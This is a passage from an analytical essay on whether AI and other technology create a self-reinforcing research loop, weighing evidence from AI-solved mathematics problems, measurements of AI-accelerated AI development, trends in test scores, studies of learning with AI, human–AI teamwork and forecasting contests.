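Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings. Transistor density has grown exponentially, so the number of doublings has risen linearly. "Exponential resources, linear progress" and "exponential resources, exponential progress" are both accurate descriptions of Moore's law. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of Bloom's paper, raises the same issue by questioning the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Whichever scale is used, the doublings would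 have come further and further apart if the number of researchers had stayed constant.

That considerably weakens *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The reply quotes Chollet's statement that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, and answers that a graph of world output refutes it. The graph does refute the statement as worded. But world output grew along with the number of workers, machines and researchers, so the graph does not show that progress would have kept its pace without those increases.

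Chollet's own explanation of the straight line is a bigger problem for his argument. In the interview, he suggests that the scientific community expects linear progress and adjusts its resources to maintain it. If investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries become available and someone makes them. In that case, the straight line reflects how much society chooses to spend, and science might go faster if society spent more.

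Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been linear, but blames human institutions and brains. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas software can be copied. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with no new physical experiments, AI might progress 50 times as fast. In Jones's equation, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.57.

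How long such a jump would last depends on β. Suppose research effort rises once, by enough to make technology grow 50 times as fast, and then stays constant. Growth would return to its old rate once technology had improved by a factor of about 3.5 with the whole-economy estimate of β (3.1), or about 300 million with the chip estimate (0.2).

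## What AI has done to the pace of research

In 2017, Yudkowsky's thousandfold researchers were imaginary. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems and were doing a growing share of the research used to develop their successors, so there is now some evidence of how much AI speeds up discovery. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where people can state a problem in advance and check the answer. AI companies also publish many figures about their own research, but these measure different quantities, and hardly any come from experiments.

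### Open problems in mathematics

In mid-2025, two AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best secondary-school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal versions of the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the pseudonymous writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had previously resolved fewer than one a year on average, and never more than four in a single year. The recent pace is more than 65 times the earlier average.

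Ranking problems by mentions prevents anyone from choosing them after seeing which ones AI has solved. But mentions measure attention, not difficulty or usefulness. The ratio also probably overstates the change in mathematics as a whole, because AI companies deliberately went after famous problems, while most mathematicians work on less famous questions that they have a better chance of answering. The pace on this list can't last either, because at most 68 of the problems are still open. At 32 every six months, they would all be solved within about 13 months, though the remaining ones may well be harder.

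OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, provided a larger sample on 6 October 2026. It posed 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 papers on 372 of them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). It classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The full solutions come to about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal for mathematics at this level.

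The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and his co-authors price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. Even $11,000 would pay for only a month or two of a mathematician's time.

Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, even though one counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement and a computer can search for it by trying millions of cases. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

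Any such count depends heavily on which problems it includes. Counting every solution equally would show a far larger acceleration than counting only famous problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results cover 90 problems from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models produced by comparing problems in pairs and judging which was more important. The website Left to Solve is at the other extreme. It opened on 26 November 2026 so that people could put their own AI agents to work on open problems. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site listed 2,616 solutions within days, but many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and some of the results were already known.

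### Why mathematics suits AI

Many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one only if somebody can recognise a correct solution, and in mathematics, software can do that. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the steps before it, so a company can run thousands of attempts and throw away the failures without a mathematician reading them. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of OpenAI's results, or about 156. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gave an earlier count of 127.

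Easy checking also helps train the models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems chosen so that a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid in moments, however hard it is to find one.

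Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. Agents on Left to Solve have produced valid proofs of wrongly stated problems. The risk is smaller for famous questions, because more people read the statement and it is often short. In October, OpenAI proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

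These advantages shrink as a field depends more on observation. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, an opinion piece, places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science, which is purely deductive like mathematics, has also had a run of major AI results. Results in physics are mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The number of solved problems is therefore good evidence about questions that pure reasoning can settle, but not about medicine or carbon capture. A group of Fields medallists also objected in an open letter that, even in mathematics, solutions may not bring understanding.

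### Measures of faster AI research

Research on AI itself falls between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. It happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success, but testing an idea can mean training a large model. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

| Evidence | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, early 2025 | Randomised trial with 16 experienced developers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
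| Technical staff, February to April 2026 | Survey of 349 people | Self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic's heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Staff survey | Median gain of 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Staff survey | Gain of about 4 times |
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | Company records | 8 times as much per day |
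| Capabilities of Anthropic's models, year to October 2026 | Outside review of internal data | About twice the earlier pace |

Only the study in the first row has a control group. METR (2025) randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them about 24 per cent faster. It slowed them down, but afterwards they still believed it had made them faster. Experienced people can therefore be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work, so their estimates of the size of the speedup deserve little trust.

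The result is out of date. METR called it a snapshot of the AI of early 2025, and models have since moved from helping with code to finishing tasks that take an expert hours or days. Most participants also had less than 50 hours of practice with the tool, according to a comment on a LessWrong post by wunan, and one who had more was 38 per cent faster with it. When METR (2026) followed up the trial, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so the measured gain was probably too low.

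Surveys avoid that difficulty but rely on people's impressions. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and did not think the evidence, which included a staff survey, adequately supported the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's employees also have reasons to think well of their product. One person quoted in wunan's post suspected that the figures for Opus 4.5 were inflated, and a commenter doubted that the true gain was above 50 per cent.

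The meaning of the fourfold gain is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading, in which the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The company was less confident in this judgment than before because its models had begun to reach the top of its most concrete tests.

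### Code, time and progress

Code written, time saved and research progress are different quantities, so staff can report a fourfold gain at a company whose research is less than twice as fast as before. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report the eightfold rise in code in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The amount of code each engineer merged was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work for longer on their own. Favaro and Clark warn that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers also ask for tools and tests they would not have bothered to write by hand.

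Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing code takes up 30 per cent of the work on a project and that AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 74 per cent as long as before, so a team can finish about 36 per cent more projects a year. If the elasticity of discoveries to research effort is 0.5, because teams often chase the same results, the same eightfold speedup in coding raises the rate of discovery by about 16 per cent.

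The share of work that AI does also differs from the gain in speed. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1 per cent in March, and took part in more than 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If the work Claude led used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time, and Claude now did it unsupervised, the staff could do about 35 per cent more. The real gain could be smaller, since people hand over the easiest tasks first and still have to check the results. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work.

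Tests of single skills can show much larger gains. Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent. But the speed test has a single clear score, while much of a researcher's job is deciding what is worth trying and working out why an experiment failed. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

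Economists estimating the strength of the loop have had to use such figures. Cunningham and colleagues relied on the gains that engineers report when they put the loop below the threshold. From those reports, they estimated that each one-point rise in an index of model capabilities has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. If engineers overstate their gains, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true figure is lower.

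### How fast one company's models improve

Researchers can avoid all these conversions by measuring progress directly. METR did so in a report published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had given it about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

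This is the most useful figure in the table because it concerns the output of research, but it is very uncertain. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to the messier ones that make up much of real work. Alternatively, Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest year look better by comparison.

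Even if the doubling figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that AI doubled the speed of research. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If AI caused just over half of it, the pace would have risen to about 1.5 times the old pace without AI, so AI made research about a third faster than it would otherwise have been. If AI caused all of it, AI made research twice as fast. This range excludes any help AI was already giving before October 2025, but it fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its speed.

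New methods can also speed up progress, even if AI did none of the research behind them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

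METR felt able to rule out growth in the computing power used for training as a rival explanation for Anthropic's doubling. Its guess that AI is the main cause rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot examine, because Anthropic removed much from the published version, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

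Some forecasters were persuaded anyway. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its timelines in November 2026. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

### Better algorithms or more computing

If a company's models improve only because it buys more chips, the improvement is an outside input and provides little evidence about the feedback loop. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high.

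Those overestimates matter because outsiders usually measure how much better a model is, estimate how much of the gain came from extra computing, and credit the rest to algorithms. If they overestimate the computing behind recent models more than that behind older ones, they will underestimate how quickly algorithms improve. This may be one reason published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. Tadepalli identifies that spread as the largest source of uncertainty about where AI research is heading.

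Kaplan's account supports the claim that research leads to better models, which is one part of the loop, but it does not show whether people or machines found the better algorithms. Computing also plays a large role in this account because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Designing proteins

The 2025 story expects faster progress in medicine as well as in computing, and medical results have to work in laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which usually requires AI built for biology. Each protein was meant to bind to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, with a success rate of about 11 per cent. Specialised models still helped to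 supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

Researchers then had to make and test the proteins. Laboratories typically order DNA that encodes each design, put it into cells, purify the resulting protein and measure whether it sticks to the target. About nine in ten designs failed, and only this lab work could show which ones worked.

A better protein-design tool reduces bench work. If each design has an 11 per cent chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory must test 26 to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 22 per cent, it would need only 13. But laboratories can test many designs in one batch, and the time a batch takes depends on the cells and instruments, so testing fewer designs may save more money than time. Binding is also an early step. A protein that binds may still be poisonous, break down in the body or have no effect on the disease.

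OpenAI's result shows that a general-purpose model can do useful work in biology. To find out whether the model speeds up discovery, researchers would need to give similar targets to teams with and without it and compare how long they take to find a working protein.

### More papers on fewer topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. Yet the range of topics studied shrank by about 5 per cent with the adoption of AI, and scientists' engagement with each other's work fell by 22 per cent.

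The study compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway, so we cannot conclude that AI tripled anyone's output. Most of the papers appeared before today's language models. The narrowing of topics is a smaller effect, but it matters for the feedback loop. If AI draws researchers towards the same questions, perhaps because there is plenty of data on them, more researchers will duplicate each other's work and extra effort will yield less.

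Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in their essay *Could AI slow science?* (2025). The numbers of papers and researchers have grown enormously while, on the measures they cite, progress has not. If something other than the production of papers holds science back, they argue, using AI to produce more of them will not speed it up. They also note that scientists who use machine learning without understanding it well have let information about the answers leak into their models' training data, an error that makes the models look more accurate than they are and affects hundreds of papers. A model that predicts well, they add, may also keep scientists attached to a wrong theory, much as astronomers once kept adjusting the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth.

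Publishing more papers could slow a field down. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of which contain an advance. Its members have time to read 500, chosen at random, so they learn of 50 advances. AI then raises the total to 3,000 papers, 200 of which contain an advance. The field now makes twice as many advances, but its members still read only 500 papers and learn of about 33 advances.

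The example depends on readers choosing at random. If AI also helped them find the 200 good papers, they could read every one and progress would at least double. Mathematics is the clearest case against the pessimistic view, since people had posed the problems long before AI solved them, and Lean can check a proof without taking up a reader's time. Critics can also dispute the premise that progress has stalled, because the evidence depends heavily on the measure, as the dispute over patents showed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest in fields where checking a result takes about as long as producing it used to, including most experimental sciences.

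## Whether new technology makes people and groups think better

Scenarios tend to assume the last link in the loop, from technology back to collective intelligence. The 2025 story, for example, takes for granted that supplements, teaching software and CyberNow glasses make people sharper. Technology could do this by improving what people can do unaided or what they can do while they have the tool. A calculator helps people while they have it but may weaken their unaided arithmetic. Engelbart, who treated people and their tools as a single system, would have counted only the combined result. But unaided ability matters to the loop because people need it to check a machine's work and to decide what the machine should work on.

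### A century of test scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) pooled 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries. They estimated that scores rose by 2.8 IQ points per decade from 1909 to 2013, or about 29 points in all.

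Scores rose by about 7 points per decade in the 1920s and early 1930s, by 3 in the three decades after the Second World War, and by 2.3 from the mid-1970s. Scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material rose about twice as fast as those on tests of knowledge, which almost stopped rising after 1987. So the gains slowed as personal computers were spreading, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would have sped them up.

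Some psychologists have attributed the rise in test scores to television, computers and video games, which they say train people to analyse images. This would explain why reasoning scores rose most. Pietschnig and Voracek do not rule this out, but they give several reasons to doubt it. The fastest rise came before most homes had such devices. Scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, although few people there had much exposure to them. And expert video-game players did no better than other people on a standard test of visual reasoning.

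Technology is more likely to have improved thinking indirectly. Possible causes of the Flynn effect include better nutrition, less disease, less lead in the blood and more schooling, and technology contributed to all of these. Pietschnig and Voracek also cite a proposal that prosperity, education and intelligence reinforce each other, which would be a version of the feedback loop. But they add that later work found that education explains economic growth better than growth explains education, which weakens the case that prosperity raises intelligence in turn. Improvements in diet and health also bring diminishing returns, as Bostrom expected.

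Intelligence test scores have since fallen in some countries. Norway has unusually good records because nearly all young men took the same tests before military service. Their average score rose among men born from 1962 to 1975 and fell among those born from 1975 to 1991. Some researchers suspected that scores were falling because less able parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this idea by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so a genetic decline in the population would appear between families but not between older and younger brothers. Both the rise and the fall appeared within families, which suggests that environmental changes caused them.

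The first method used in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) showed a much smaller decline within families than between them. The two estimates agreed once the researchers allowed for changes in the effect of birth order, for the tendency of a high scorer's brothers to be closer to average, and for missing scores among men whose brothers scored badly. These corrections are sensible, and even the first method showed a decline within families. The study did not identify the environmental cause.

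It is also unclear whether Norwegians became better or worse at thinking in general. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) analysed the separate parts of the test, which the armed forces have kept unchanged since 1954. The rise came mostly from puzzles made of shapes, and the fall mostly from word comprehension and arithmetic. Neither reflected a change in general ability. One explanation, from the review *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, is that young people now rely on digital tools for calculation and that the vocabulary questions have become dated. If that is right, technology lowered the scores without making people worse at solving problems when they have a phone.

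### Skills in the smartphone years

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults on tasks closer to everyday life and work. Twenty-seven countries and economies took part both in 2023 and in an earlier round between six and eleven years before. OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* reports how many of them improved:

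| Skill | Rose | No clear change | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 2 | 14 | 11 |
| Numeracy | 8 | 12 | 7 |

Ageing and immigration account for only a modest part of the declines, and rising education did not make up for them. About a quarter of people took the first round on paper, while everyone took the second on a tablet, but a field trial suggested that this made little difference.

Average scores may be a poor guide to the effect on science, because researchers come mainly from among the highest scorers. Most of the decline in literacy was among the lowest scorers. In 11 countries and economies, the share of adults in the top two levels of numeracy rose while the share at the bottom did not change. A country's pool of potential researchers could therefore have improved even if its average did not change.

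The results for teenagers are worse. Between 2015 and 2025, the average reading score of 15-year-olds in OECD countries fell by 28 points, which OECD (2026) equates to about one and a half years of learning. Mathematics fell by 22 points, or just over a year. Chatbots cannot have started this decline, because OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* dates the peak in reading to around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Teenagers spent more time on screens and read less for pleasure as scores fell, but NDTV's *Are Teenagers Becoming Weaker Readers In Digital Age?* reports that the OECD does not attribute the decline to any one cause.

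These surveys cannot show what would have happened without smartphones and the internet. But they are evidence against the idea that cheap devices and instant access to information raise most people's unaided skills, since both were widespread in rich countries throughout the period.

### Learning with AI

The teaching software in the 2025 story was meant to improve on general access to information by explaining a subject and letting pupils practise it. AI tutors can now do this, and 46 per cent of pupils in OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* (The Indian Express).

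There is little strong evidence about what students gain from AI. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when it produced work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Students often enjoyed working with AI without learning more from it. Some studies found gains that lasted three days to a week, but none has yet shown that they last much longer.

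*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of the two uses. Nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey had access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. The ordinary version raised practice grades by 48 per cent, but when the students later worked without it, their grades were 17 per cent lower than those of students who had never had AI. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127 per cent and avoided most of the later harm. Since both versions used the same model, the difference must come from how it was set up. But even the students who had the hints ended up roughly where they would have been without AI.

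A smaller trial had a more encouraging result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it, with a random subset allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later, the gap was 3.9 points. Students who had AI write for them handed in better essays at the time but had no advantage in the essays they wrote unaided a week later.

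That last comparison rests on about seven students, if half of the 211 were allowed to use AI. About 70 per cent of those allowed to use it did so, and only 9 per cent of those users mainly had it do the work for them. They also chose to use AI this way, and students who hand over an essay may differ from their classmates in other ways. The overall gain does not have this weakness, but a better score on one topic after a week is weak evidence that a student will become a better researcher.

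Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. The models in the two student trials, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now well out of date. Newer models can explain more but can also do more of the homework, so they could make these results better or worse.

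### People and AI on the same task

Tests of unaided ability leave out much of AI's benefit, because researchers can use AI while they work. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

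When people were better than AI at a task, people and AI together usually did better than either alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

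A person who is good at a task can often tell when AI has made a mistake, but a less skilled person is more likely to overrule it when it is right. Suppose AI gets 90 cases out of 100 right and a person overrules it in ten. If the person corrects three mistakes but changes seven right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 86 right, four fewer than the AI alone.

Losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people and AI created something together, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better than the better of the two did alone, but only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks, and the advantage could be due to chance. All the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since become the stronger partner in many more tasks, and if the pattern in these experiments holds, that makes it harder for a person to add anything.

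*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with one person working without AI, the quality of the solutions improved as follows:

| Who worked on the problem | Gain in standard deviations |
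|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and giving that person a partner barely raised average performance. But pairs with AI produced more of the very best solutions, which may matter more in research, where a few results account for much of the progress. The experiment did not include AI working alone, so we cannot tell how much the people contributed.

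Both studies support the claim that technology lets people do more when they use it. They do not give an elasticity, because a gain in standard deviations on a short task is not a percentage change in the ability to solve scientific problems.

### Better stories that are more alike

A tool can improve each person's work and still weaken the group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask an AI model for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers who did not know which stories had involved AI rated those from the five-idea group about 8 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful (for example, more suitable for publication) than those from people who worked alone. The least creative writers gained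 the most. But stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other than stories written without them.

Similarity does little harm to an individual writer, but it can harm research, where a group benefits from trying different approaches. As noted earlier, if 69 researchers work independently and each has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them will solve it. Suppose AI doubles each researcher's chance to 2 per cent but also steers them towards the same ideas, so that the 69 try only 20 distinct approaches. The group's chance then falls to 33 per cent.

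AI does not always make people's work more alike. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, graders thought the essays that students wrote with AI were better, and a comparison of the texts found them no more alike than the essays written without it. Most of those students used AI to explain concepts, while Doshi and Hauser's writers asked it for ideas. To keep their ideas varied, researchers could also use several models, or ask one model for hundreds of ideas and discard the obvious ones. Scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics, which suggests that they do not do this enough, although the study that found this could not establish cause.

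### Groups made of machines

If AI works better without a human partner on a growing number of tasks, the group that solves a problem may contain no people. Forecasting is a good test because nobody knows the answers in advance and events eventually reveal them. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs.

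| Period | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| May to August 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 come from Metaculus, and Ben Wilson reports the latest in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means the professionals typically gave about 22 per cent more probability to what happened, for instance 60 per cent where the bots gave 49. The latest gap is a statistical tie, equivalent to the bots giving 59.8 per cent in that example. The gap was similarly small in the spring, when 173 bots competed on 297 questions in the Metaculus contest.

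Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with people selected for their outstanding record in earlier contests. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by such people, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects that AI which follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. The company also says that AI has not matched its forecasters in its own work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as well, but the 2026 rounds no longer support that claim. Its caution about long-range questions is fair, because the contests use questions that are resolved within months.

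The Metaculus contest does not show whether the bots gained from being a team. Bots built on the same few models may make the same mistakes, so combining ten of them may add less than combining ten people. The improvement over the year could have come entirely from better models. Whether it came from teamwork or better models matters little for the feedback loop, because better models are also a product of technology.

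This means the loop can close even if human ability does not improve, because effective research effort includes work by machines. If AI does a quarter of the effective research in a field, and 1 per cent better technology enables it to do 2 per cent more, total effort rises by 0.5 per cent. If AI's share grows to three-quarters, the same improvement raises total effort by 1.5 per cent. Better technology therefore raises research effort more as machines take over more of the work. This calculation assumes that machines and people can replace each other, and steps that only people can do would reduce the gain.

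Falling school scores would do little to slow a loop of this kind, but they could leave fewer people able to understand the machines' discoveries.

### Solved problems and human understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solved problem is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They think AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark.

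Before AI, solutions to famous problems were a reasonable proxy for mathematical understanding, because mathematicians could seldom find them without developing new ideas and explaining them to colleagues. Once a machine can produce a proof and software can check it, the number of solved problems can rise while people's understanding stays the same.

The distinction is older than AI. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians produce "human understanding". Thurston also recalled that after he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians left the field. They thought he was finishing it off, although he believed many good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort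 into teaching people his way of thinking, and the field grew. This is one man's recollection, but it shows how a burst of solutions could reduce the number of people working on a subject.

Many mathematicians share the concern about AI. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that more than 2,100 had signed the Leiden Declaration, a statement of the profession's values. It also reports that the AI industry hopes to develop a more general ability to reason by proving theorems. A company with that aim can count a proof as progress even if nobody reads it, because the work may help produce a better model.

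There is a good argument that such results still raise collective intelligence, because people often build on things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it reduces pain, and mathematicians often use a theorem without having studied its proof. Other programs can also use a result in Lean in further proofs before anyone understands it. People can still study a proof that nobody understands today, perhaps with an AI model to explain it. On this view, the medallists correctly describe what mathematicians value but are mistaken about what science needs to advance.

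Whether new technology makes people and groups think better depends partly on whose intelligence we measure. If we measure how fast people and machines solve problems together, a proof nobody has read counts as soon as it helps with the next one, but if we measure what people can do, it counts only once somebody learns from it. Thurston's experience suggests a practical test for either definition, which is to check whether neighbouring problems become easier, and for whom. Most of AI's major results in mathematics are only months old, so it is too early to apply that test.

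## Combining the links

Technology adds to research effort, but it also makes further progress harder. Whether the loop fades, holds steady or runs away depends on which effect is stronger, and the Jones equation lets us compare them. If a 1 per cent gain in technology raises effective research effort by *a* per cent, then:

loop strength = 1 − β + (λ × *a*)

The first part, 1 − β, is the direct effect of existing technology on new progress. The second part, λ × *a*, is its indirect effect through research effort. The total exceeds one, so that growth accelerates by itself, only when λ × *a* is greater than β.

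### What the loop would need from people

The published values of β set very different targets:

| Case | λ | β | *a* needed | What each doubling of technology must do to research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1 | 3.1 | Above 3.1 | Multiply it by more than 8.6 |
| US economy, allowing for duplicated work | 0.75 | 2.4 | Above 3.2 | Multiply it by more than 9.2 |
| Computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | Above 0.2 | Multiply it by more than 1.15 |

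Technology in the United States has improved by about 1.6 per cent a year. Based on the economy-wide figures, keeping growth steady would require that improvement to increase research effort by about 5 per cent a year, or about sevenfold over a 40-year career. No known effect of schooling, drugs or embryo selection is close to that large. Population once responded to technology almost strongly enough, since in Kremer's model 1 per cent better technology supported 3 per cent more people, but it no longer responds that strongly.

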